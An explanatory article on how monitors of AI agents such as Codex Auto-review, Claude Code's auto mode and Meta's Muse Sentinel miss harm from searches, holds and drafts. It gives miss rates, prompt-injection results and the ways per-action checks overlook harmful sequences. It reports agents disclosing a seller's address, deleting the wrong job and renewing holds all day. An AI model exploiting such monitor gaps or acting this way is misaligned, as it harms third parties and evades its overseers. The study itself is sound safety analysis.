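# Harms from AI agents' non-binding actions that monitors do not check

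## Non-binding actions and the checks placed on agents

An AI agent is a language model that operates software on someone's behalf. Companies sell agents that book travel, write and run code, answer customers and shop. An agent can spend money or delete files while its user is asleep, so the people who deploy one usually put checks on it. Most of these checks apply when the agent commits someone to something, such as by making a purchase, deploying new software or sending a message. But agents also take many non-binding actions, which commit nobody. They search, reserve, draft and propose, and they abandon some of what they start. These actions can harm people before a commitment is made, or even if none follows, and often no check covers them.

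After crowdsourcing 211 definitions of "agent", Willison (2025) settled on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function the model can ask for, such as a flight search or a payment. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, and a surrounding program (the harness) carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or hits some other stopping condition. Most checks examine these tool calls.

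### Why checks gather at commitment

Having users approve every action quickly becomes impractical. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They point out that a user who has to review every action loses much of the value of having an agent.

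People also stop reading the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Usage data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) are consistent with this. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the increase as growing trust, because experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Under either interpretation, users review fewer individual actions before the agent takes them.

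Designers therefore limit how many actions need approval, and commitments are the natural ones to include. They are rare. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, and its own model judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, though, so the share could be quite different for a shopping agent. Commitments are also easy to recognise. A payment goes through a checkout page and a deployment through a known command, so a simple rule can catch them. And because they are hard to undo, they need to be checked beforehand.

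Another reason, according to Passi and Singh, is that adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, turns the usual practice into a rule. The agent should stop and ask a human if any of three conditions holds:

*p* < *τ*, or *a* ∈ *A*, or *c* > *B*

Here *p* is the estimated chance of success, *τ* is a confidence threshold, *a* is the action, *A* is the set of irreversible actions, *c* is the cost, and *B* is the amount the agent may spend alone. A free seat reservation meets none of the conditions, because it costs nothing, the agent can release it at any time, and the agent has every reason to expect it to work. The hundredth reservation would not meet them either. Some deployed products draw the line in a similar place. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues,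 2026) reports that four of its 30 agents put checks only on high-risk steps such as authentication and payments.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

A *committed action*, such as a payment, a deployment or a sent message, binds its author or changes a record in a way the author cannot simply withdraw. A *non-binding action* is one its author can withdraw or never complete, such as a query, a draft, a proposal or an unfilled order. Another example is a *hold*, a temporary reservation that keeps a good or resource from others without a purchase.

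A *monitor* is a person, rule or model that inspects an agent's actions and can block or report them. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, describe a monitor outside the agent that compares each proposed action with the authority the user granted, then permits the action, narrows it or passes it to a human. An *approval gate* is a point at which an action waits until a monitor allows it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate in which fixed rules first block dangerous actions, other rules let low-risk ones through, and a human decides on the rest. To write those rules, designers ask whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. The second question is about mistakes, but a hold that works as intended can also shut somebody out.

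The *monitored action space* is the set of an agent's possible actions that a monitor inspects. If a monitor watches only payments, the set contains one action, making a payment.

*Effect* here means any change an action makes outside the agent, including what others learn from it and what they can no longer do. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) has a passage headed "Proposals are not effects" and reserves the term for actions that an authoritative service has checked and admitted. This makes sense for protecting an institution's records, but it leaves out changes that occur when a colleague reads a proposal and acts on it.

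"Binding", "reversible" and "without effect" mean different things. An action is reversible if whoever took it can restore whatever it changed.

| Everyday act | Binding? | Reversible? | Effect on others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a non-refundable concert ticket | Yes | No | Yes |
| Buying shoes from a shop that refunds returns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asking a shop to put its last coat aside until evening | No | Yes | Yes |
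| Asking a colleague whether the boss is about to resign | No | No | Yes |
| Writing a shopping list at home and tearing it up | No | Yes | No |

The coat is the most difficult case, because releasing it puts the rack back as it was at noon but doesn't bring back the customer who came in at one o'clock, saw no coat and bought another across the street. The question about the boss is difficult for a different reason. It binds nobody and changes no record, but once asked, it can't be taken back.

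Safety designs for agents tend to treat reversible actions as harmless. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military agents, scores every action from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible) and makes the agent stop for human re-authorisation once the running total of its scores reaches a limit. Its example of an action that scores 0 is a read-only database query, which changes no stored data. An agent could therefore run any number of these queries without raising the total, whatever it learned from them or revealed by making them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform for scientific computing, also exempts read-only actions from approval.

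Anthropic's figures suggest that the stand-in is a poor one. The company had its model rate the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records, which only reads data, scored 4.4. That is higher than the 3.6 for deploying bug fixes to live web applications, which is clearly a committed action. The ratings are one model's judgements, and Anthropic treats them as comparative, not as precise measurements.

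Reversibility is also limited. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, provides rollback for anything within the system's own control, but states that it may not be able to reverse sent emails, published messages and calls to outside services. Holds and queries mostly run on other parties' computers. The agent may be able to cancel a reservation, but it cannot undo what the other party did in the meantime.

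### A trip to Bergen

In an invented case, a company's finance director asks an agent to arrange two nights in Bergen for four people. The company is quietly considering buying a shipyard there. A monitor inspects only the agent's payments.

The agent first searches several fare sites, then searches a hotel site for four rooms within walking distance of the shipyard. None of these searches are sent to the monitor. The sites' operators now have a record of who wants to be near the shipyard and when. Perhaps nobody will ever look at it, but the company's secret is slightly less secure, and no cancellation will undo that.

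The agent next reserves seats. The airline lets customers hold them free for 24 hours, and the agent, unsure which flight the director will prefer, holds four on each of three flights. Again nothing is sent to the monitor, because the agent hasn't paid for anything. The morning flight had five seats left and now has one, and the airline's pricing software has raised the fare. A family of three who wanted that flight can't book it, and somebody travelling alone pays more. Eight of the twelve seats will go back on sale tomorrow, but by then the family will have made other plans.

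Then the agent drafts an email proposing dates to the three colleagues and saves it in the team's shared mailbox. In a private folder, the draft would have been comparable to the shopping list in the table. But because the mailbox is shared, an assistant opens the draft, takes the dates as settled and starts moving meetings, while the monitor still has nothing to inspect.

The agent now writes to a hotel, asking it to keep four rooms and a meeting room for guests who will arrive after midnight. By the definitions above, this is a committed action because the sender can't take back a delivered message, even though the message obliges nobody to pay for anything. The payment monitor still misses it. The hotel's manager turns down another enquiry and asks a receptionist to stay late.

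Kinchlow (2026) reported in *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address* that in September 2026 Meta's agent Muse gave out a Facebook Marketplace seller's pickup address and arranged a deal that brought a buyer to the seller's home. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, adds that the buyer came with his wife and daughter, waited 20 minutes and gave up. The seller had not known about the conversation. No sale took place, so a payment gate would not have triggered.

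The payment in Bergen comes last. The agent picks the morning flight and submits one charge for four seats, and the monitor starts checking at this point. It receives a payee, an amount and perhaps an itinerary, all in order. The director then gets a prompt to approve or refuse the charge. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes a similar check, in which Muse has to obtain separate approval for each purchase. If the director refuses, she keeps her money and the four seats go back on sale, but the search records remain, the family is on another flight, and the receptionist has already cancelled her evening.

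### Uninspected actions and uninspected sequences

The Bergen monitor failed because the searches, holds, draft and message were outside the set of actions it inspected. Checks on finished work can fail in the same way. Passi and Singh describe a biology lab that asked an agent to compare fruit flies' speeds with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went back through the steps.

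Monitoring more kinds of actions addresses this kind of failure, though it adds delay and false alarms. It doesn't help when a monitor inspects every action but judges each one alone. Placing a hold on one flight is a normal use of the airline's hold button. But if the agent renews its three holds each time they lapse because the director hasn't decided, twelve seats stay off sale for as long as the agent keeps running, and each request still looks the same as an innocent one.

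Li and Zhao make a related argument that the text of an instruction to delete user 7731 contains nothing harmful, and that the harm lies in how the authority the deletion exercises compares with the authority the user granted. They test for overreach by checking whether an action exceeds that grant. This protects the user well, but it would allow the agent to hold the twelve seats if the director had told it to hold whatever it needed, even though she can grant authority only over her own money and the family never gave her any say over theirs.

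*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the harm is visible only across a sequence of actions. An agent diagnosing an outage reads application logs, which happen to contain an API key (a password that programs use). It summarises the failures, writes a note on the repair and prepares a message to the on-call team. A check on each call finds nothing wrong, because the agent needs to read the logs and is expected to tell the team. But the message draws on a summary of logs that contain the key, so it could expose the key. A filter that searches the outgoing text for the literal key can miss it if the agent has paraphrased or encoded it.

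They also explain why checking the same information more carefully would not help. A monitor has access to only part of an agent's history. If a harmful history and a harmless one are identical in that part, the monitor can't reliably tell them apart. In Bergen, an agent that held four seats once and an agent that held twelve for a week would both end with the same charge for four seats, so a payment monitor could not distinguish them.

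Chen and colleagues then built 45 risky workflows with several tools each. With no defence, all 45 ended in a policy violation. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of them in time, and the system they propose, which validates the task as a whole before releasing its outward effects, stopped all 45. Because they chose the workflows to be risky and wrote the modelled checks themselves, these results don't estimate how often monitors fail in ordinary use. The results do show that the gap exists and that a monitor with access to the whole task can close at least part of it.

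The timing of a check matters as well as what the supervisor can see. The live-oversight test in *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives an AI supervisor everything the agent has done so far, so it could in principle notice a bad sequence. But the test consults the supervisor only when the agent is about to do something irreversible. Such a supervisor could read about all the Bergen holds just before the payment and stop the payment, but the seats would already have been off sale for a week.

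Anthropic's 0.8% figure also doesn't measure how much harm there is to find. The company had to analyse each call in isolation and couldn't reconstruct how calls combined into longer sequences, so its study would count a harmful sequence of reversible calls only as separate reversible calls.

Non-binding actions can harm people in four ways. They can deny a resource to others. *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a test in which reporters used Muse to keep second-hand luxury goods on hold for hours at an online shop. Non-binding actions can also change beliefs and prices, as when a trader places a large order that makes demand look strong, then cancels it. They can disclose information, because whoever runs a search engine or database can read the queries sent to it. Finally, they can make people or machines start acting before anyone has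 agreed to anything, as happened with the receptionist in Bergen.

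## Which actions current agent products check

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have described which of their agents' actions go to a monitor. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents, which edit a project's files and run commands. Meta's Muse is a personal agent that shops, books travel and writes email. Each company draws a boundary around the agent's workspace and concentrates its checks on actions that cross it, rather than checking only payments like the monitor in Bergen. The companies differ on where that boundary lies and when a person has to decide.

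### Codex and the edge of the sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer and the network. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit those in a preset folder, and run local commands. It needs the user's permission to do anything else, even fetch a web page. Until April 2026, the only alternative was Full Access mode, which removes both the limits and the permission requests.

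OpenAI then added a third mode, Auto-review, in which a second Codex agent receives the requests that used to go to the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The second agent considers what the user asked for, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact, then approves or denies the action. It gives a reason for each denial so that Codex can look for a safer way to continue.

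For example, of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and Auto-review inspected none of them. It reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The older mode would have interrupted a user for all 720. The proportions vary with the task and the user's sandbox settings.

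OpenAI also gives an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% for all actions, which counts those that stayed in the sandbox as approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions it reviewed.

Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review partly on synthetic cases because OpenAI's traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure how many it catches. They report recall, the share of harmful actions a monitor catches (one minus the false-negative rate). Recall was 90.3% for overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted, for example by weakening a security setting. For prompt injection, in which text planted in a file or web page hijacks the agent, recall was 99.3% across three types of attack. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although many of the extra misses were cases the researchers also considered minor. On a third test,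 MonitoringBench [Hard], recall was 96.1%, counting a trajectory as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it.

The first two figures cover only actions that reach the reviewer, so they don't apply to the 9,280. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions might act "within the sandbox in ways Auto-review never sees", and they recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk, such as reading the model's reasoning.

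A reviewer can also check a harmful action and still allow it. If the Bergen agent had run in Codex with the default settings, its seat holds would have gone to Auto-review, because they need the network. But Auto-review is meant to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm to the user or the user's organisation, such as leaked secrets and deleted data. It would probably approve the holds, because the agent can release the seats, the director asked for flights, and the family that loses out has no connection to the company.

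### The three tiers of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally required users to approve every file write and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a mode in which a classifier model makes most of these decisions by labeling each action as allowed or blocked.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides the agent's actions into three tiers:

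- **Tools that can't modify state.** Reading files, searching text, navigating code and updating a to-do list all run without review. So does anything the user's own rules allow, except that auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
- **Edits inside the project.** The agent can write and change files in the project folder without a call to the classifier.
- **Everything else.** The classifier reviews shell commands, web fetches, connections to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and the launch of helper agents.

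Auto mode sends web page fetches to the classifier but not local file reads, though both are kinds of reading. A web request reveals information to the site's operator, as the hotel searches near the shipyard did. Auto mode therefore covers some non-binding actions that a rule exempting all read-only actions would miss.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool results, which might contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when this material was left in. It missed the fewest when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

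Because the classifier doesn't receive tool results, it can't determine whether an agent trying to cancel job "abc123" found that name in a query or invented it. With a series of holds, the classifier could in principle detect from the earlier tool calls that the agent was renewing the same reservation for the tenth time, but it would not receive the airline's reply that only one seat was left.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting others. The last group comes closest to protecting third parties. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this, partly because the job might have been somebody else's. Anthropic's examples for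 this group are all changes to shared systems, such as pushing code straight to a project's main version or modifying jobs the agent didn't create. Occupying something that other people are waiting for is a different kind of harm, and none of the four groups explicitly includes it.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured both on three sets of actions:

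| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic, because those actions came from real sessions, but it is also the least certain. It represents about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

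### Auto mode as the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. An update in October extended this to most of the company's Claude apps. By then the classifier had some firmer rules, including one designed to ensure that it never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. Users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

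The announcement also contains newer error rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never been given some of these attacks, so the improvement can't all come from patching known examples. However, the attacks were more malicious than ordinary agent behaviour, so the 7% is not an update of the earlier 17%.

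A second evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, compared the two coding products by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap seems to come from the models. With no permission checks, attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, against 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had very few such attacks to stop. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

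Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. The severity scale also doesn't help much with non-binding actions. Zero means a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, and seven means an action such as deleting rows from a live database. Keeping somebody off a flight for a week is technically reversible but happens outside the workspace, so it's unclear how a grader would score it.

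Some customers add their own checks, mostly on commitments. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, who had set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, which makes business software, checks each tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted, but lets research agents draft proposals and run experiments overnight.

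### Muse and its Sentinel

Meta launched Muse in September 2026. Muse works mostly on other companies' websites, so a boundary around its computer serves a different purpose from one around a coding project. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta gives each user a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and the agent runs in an isolated part of it. The agent interacts with the outside world only through a component called Sentinel, which it can't override. In its launch statement, Meta (2026) makes the stronger claim that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

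On this description, Muse's monitored action space includes every search and hold that the Bergen agent made. The user's approval gate is much narrower.

Users set part of the policy through permissions. A user who connects an email account chooses whether Muse may only read mail or also send it, so they could let it search their inbox for a school's term dates but not reply to the school. Axios reports that users can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* describes Sentinel itself as distinguishing read access from write access, allowing low-risk tasks and stopping before consequential ones.

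Meta says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, even when it has write access. According to GeekRadar, this applies even if the user has saved a card and connected a shop account. But Muse can continue comparing products and preparing an order after the user has closed the app, and a standing request to look for a gift may run for days. The user can view the browser, take it over or stop the task, and a log records what Muse has done.

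Holds don't fit easily into this scheme, because they are neither reads nor purchases. If Sentinel treats a hold as part of a shopping task the user has already authorised, the hold can go ahead without a prompt. Reporters have used Muse to keep luxury goods on hold for hours. Messages aren't clearly categorised either. Email is on Meta's list of sensitive actions, yet the Marketplace deal in September went ahead without the seller knowing there had been a conversation.

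### Approval fatigue

The makers ask people so rarely mainly because of approval fatigue. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, rising to 97% by August. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most requests are harmless. Auto-review, which doesn't get tired, accepts 99% of requests.

An experiment in Anthropic's August announcement is more convincing. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode alone stopped 800 commands, and the testers alone stopped 6.

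The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user and may have been less careful, but low stakes alone don't explain the decline.

Frequent prompts can also lead people to switch off protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Meta's executives made a similar point to Axios when explaining why Muse doesn't ask about every small step.

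This argument applies to every kind of effect, since a tired user will approve a hold as readily as a deletion. It supports asking users for approval less often, but not exempting actions from automated review, because auto mode's block rate stayed flat however long the session ran. The reason for exempting them is that each review adds delay and uses computing power.

People may also be better at judging whole plans than individual actions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some plan rejections are surely about taste or design rather than danger. Still, a director who reads "hold four seats on each of three flights until you decide" can object to the whole arrangement, which she couldn't do as easily if she saw only twelve separate prompts or one charge at the end.

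### What sandboxes and version control leave out

The argument for leaving actions unreviewed depends on limiting what they can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that allows reads, allows writes inside the workspace and denies network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

This argument is strong while the network stays closed, because an agent that can't reach an airline or a hotel can't hold seats, reveal a travel plan or send a message there. But a closed network doesn't prevent harm inside the workspace. If colleagues share the project folder, a draft saved there can mislead them, as the draft in the Bergen mailbox did.

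A sandbox also protects less with each outside destination the agent may use. Anthropic reports that files left the sandbox of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, through a destination on the permitted list, even though the sandbox worked as designed. The company now suggests treating permission to reach a destination as permission to do everything the agent can do there. A coding agent can often work with a short list of destinations, but a shopping agent needs access to the shops. Muse's virtual machine protects the user's data and keeps other people's agents out, but it doesn't protect another customer who wants the same item.

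Anthropic relies on version control for edits inside a project. Version control software records versions of files so that people can compare and restore them. This protects against an unwanted change to a recorded file as long as somebody notices the change before a person or program uses the file. If an automated job runs overnight with a wrong setting, restoring the old setting in the morning won't recover the computing time.

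Another gap concerns work that the user hasn't yet saved to the project's history. If an agent discards it, there may be no earlier version to restore. Anthropic has partly addressed this by giving the classifier the project's current state before it evaluates a command that could discard such work.

Version control also keeps no record of a web search or a reservation on someone else's site. With Muse's activity log, the user can find out afterwards that the agent held an item and for how long, but the shop's other customers have no access to the log.

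## Holds and reservations that shut others out

Many sellers set stock aside for a customer who hasn't paid yet. Otherwise a shop with one handbag could sell it to somebody else while the first customer was typing in a card number. The seller puts a time limit on each hold so that people can't reserve goods indefinitely, and the handbag goes back on sale if the customer hasn't paid by then.

The limit works largely because renewing a hold is tedious. A person who wanted to keep the handbag off the market all day would have to return to the website every 20 minutes. Few people would bother, but an agent can keep renewing the hold for as long as it runs.

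Some shops' rules make this easier. A.S.Adventure's help page *How long will an item be reserved for me* describes a 15-minute hold that restarts for the whole basket whenever the customer adds a new item. This gives a family time to choose equipment for a walking holiday, but an agent could keep ten jackets off sale by adding a different pair of socks every 14 minutes, unless the shop has some other limit. Over six hours this would take 35 additions to the basket, including the jackets, compared with 240 if the agent had to renew each jacket separately.

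### Ten listings on The RealReal

The RealReal, an online shop for second-hand luxury goods, lets customers hold an item in the cart for 20 minutes, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It doesn't allow indefinite holds because it has only one of each item and wants every shopper to have a chance at it. Customers who need longer can bookmark an item instead.

In October 2026, Mia Sato, a reporter at The Verge, used Meta's Muse to get around this limit. According to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours*, which summarises Sato's article of 22 October, she told Muse to put the ten newest listings from a brand of her choice into her cart and to add them again whenever the holds expired. Muse did this for much of the day, with short gaps between rounds. Nobody else could buy the items during the holds. Muse bought none of them, and Sato ended the test herself.

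EconoTimes' shorter account, *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart*, could be read as saying that Sato repeated the request each time the holds ran out. A single standing instruction seems more likely, since Radar Digital explicitly describes one. The difference matters because a user who has to ask every 20 minutes is still doing the tedious part.

If the test had run for exactly six hours, each item would have needed 18 consecutive 20-minute holds. Holding ten items would have taken 180 cart additions, with no payment to approve, and made the items unavailable for 3,600 item-minutes (10 items × 360 minutes), ignoring the gaps between holds.

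The number of people this shuts out depends on demand. If one serious buyer a day looked at each listing, at a random time, 3,600 item-minutes of holds would turn away 2.5 buyers on average, and some of them would come back later. The number could be much higher for listings like the ones Sato chose, which were new and from a popular brand. Radar Digital points out that the test doesn't prove that any customer gave up on a purchase or lost money.

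Sato also asked Muse to hold the goods this way, so her test shows that it would do so on request and that neither Meta's safeguards nor The RealReal's prevented it. The test isn't evidence that Muse would do this unprompted. But a user could cause the same problem without bad intentions, for example by telling an agent "don't let anyone else get these until my sister has chosen one".

In response, Meta pointed to users' ability to intervene and to Muse's purchase approvals. Neither safeguard helps the other customers, because the user wanted the holds and so had no reason to intervene, and Muse bought nothing that would need approval.

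The RealReal's position changed within days. Luke Friang, its chief technology officer, first told The Verge that outside agents could continue to browse, access accounts and interact with the marketplace. He said the company had protections against automation that harms the customer experience. By 27 October, Yildirim was reporting that the company would make it harder for shopping agents to log in, add items to carts and check out. These restrictions also affect agents whose users intend to buy.

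### Denial of inventory and seat churning

Security specialists used the term "denial of inventory" before people had shopping agents. It refers to a bot holding limited stock and never completing the purchase, so other people can't buy it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, includes it in a published list of automated threats to websites. The category also covers unpaid reservations of hotel rooms, restaurant tables and flight seats. OWASP distinguishes it from scalping, in which the bot acquires the goods.

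A shop's defences against denial of inventory depend partly on recognising the bot, which is harder when the bot is a customer's agent. Levine, Edwards and Elias (2025), in *Tracking Agentic Commerce Through Black Friday and Cyber Monday*, warn that most agents look identical to ordinary browsers and that they now operate inside customers' logged-in accounts. They write for HUMAN Security, which sells software for detecting and controlling agents. Sato's agent was acting for a real customer and needed only ten cart additions every 20 minutes.

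Airlines have long had a version of this problem without bots. A travel agency can often reserve a seat and pay by a later deadline. Some agencies cancelled and rebooked the same seat just before each deadline to get more time, a practice airlines call churning. Each booking looks ordinary, but together they can make the seat unavailable for weeks. If the customer then decides not to travel, the airline has little time left to sell it. Many airlines forbid churning and charge the agency for it. They can do this because they know which agency made each booking, whereas a shop may know only an email address.

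### SYN floods and SYN cookies

Computer networks had a similar problem, and engineers found a remedy that removes most of the harm. To connect to a server, a client computer sends a short request called a SYN. The server replies and sets aside memory for the half-open connection, which the client completes by sending an acknowledgement.

In a SYN flood, an attacker sends a server many connection requests (SYNs), usually with false return addresses, and never acknowledges the replies. The server can hold only a limited number of half-open connections, and once it reaches that limit, it turns legitimate clients away until old entries expire. A SYN flood disrupted Panix, a New York internet provider, in September 1996. Each SYN looked like one a legitimate client might send, and a monitor that inspected only completed connections would have missed the attack because the attacker never completed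 one.

Making the entries expire sooner helps somewhat, but the attacker can respond by sending SYNs faster. Later that month, Daniel J. Bernstein and Eric Schenk worked out a different approach, known as SYN cookies. The server's reply already contains a 32-bit number, and the client's acknowledgement has to contain that number plus one. With SYN cookies, the server constructs the number from information it can check later:

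*number* = 5 bits from a slow clock, then 3 bits for the largest packet size, then 24 bits from a hash

The hash is a scrambled summary of the two computers' addresses, their port numbers and the clock, calculated with a secret that only the server has. The server sends the number and keeps no record of the request. If an acknowledgement arrives, the server subtracts one from the number it carries, recalculates the hash and checks whether the two hashes match. The server sets memory aside only after a match, which means somebody at the client's address received the reply. An attacker using a false address never receives the number and has about a one in 16.8 million chance of guessing the hash.

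With SYN cookies, an unfinished request no longer takes space from other clients, so the server doesn't have to work out which requests are malicious. Honest clients may lose some connection settings that don't fit in the cookie, so servers often use cookies only when their space for half-open connections runs out. Cookies don't stop an attacker who uses a real address and completes the connections, though the server then has an address it can block or limit.

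### How much agents buy and how often they visit

One objection is that agents shop too little for any of this to matter. Brodzinski (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not Your Next Customer*, collected company statements from late 2026. Agents ordered four Uber rides in a quarter. In the week of Halloween, they placed about 500 Uber Eats orders, against a total that Brodzinski gives as 320 million. DoorDash, which delivers around 10 million orders a day, had several hundred from agents in a quarter. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the number of agent bookings "very non-material". Agents seem somewhat more active in retail, but Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts their share at only about one order in 6,150.

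Other figures show rapid growth. According to Yildirim, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents, mostly for shopping. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's merchant network, found 197 times as many agent orders between 26 and 30 November as in the previous year's peak season. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders in Forter's data, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026).

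Angelo (2026) reports in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* that Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic in the 45 days after the release of Muse and similar products. Agile Brand Guide cites HUMAN Security for a 150-fold rise during Cyber Week, the shopping period around Black Friday.

The two sets of figures are compatible, because agent shopping started from almost nothing. In 2025, Levine and colleagues counted millions of agent visits a month, while HUMAN processed trillions of interactions a week. Akamai, which runs a large content delivery network, found that AI bots of all kinds made up only 1% to 1.5% of bot traffic to US commerce sites. Most of these companies sell products for managing agents, so they have a reason to emphasise growth. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026)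 reports a 91% increase in AI traffic to US retail sites. But Adobe has previously used "AI traffic" to mean visits from people who click a link in a chatbot, so the figure may include few agents or none.

Low counts of agent orders are some evidence that agents' holds are rare too, because if few people send agents to DoorDash, few can be using them to hold things there. But shoppers have little reason to put a hot meal on hold, so DoorDash is a poor guide to how often agents hold items at The RealReal, concert tickets or restaurant tables. The companies may also undercount agents' orders. Uber and DoorDash offer interfaces for agents, and if they count only orders placed through those, they would mistake an order that an agent places through an ordinary browser for a person's.

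A larger problem is that order counts can't measure this harm even when they are accurate. Sato's test would not have added to The RealReal's count of agent orders. If a thousand people had run the same test at the same time on different listings, 10,000 items would have been off sale and the count would still not have changed. Someone reading the count might even have concluded that agents mattered less than they did, because all those visits produced no sales.

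Traffic figures cover more of what agents do, but they don't distinguish holding an item from looking at it. Levine and colleagues found that 83.3% of agent activity over the 2025 Black Friday weekend took place on product and search pages and just over 2% involved payment or checkout. Looking at a product doesn't stop anyone else from buying it, so most of that traffic probably shut nobody out.

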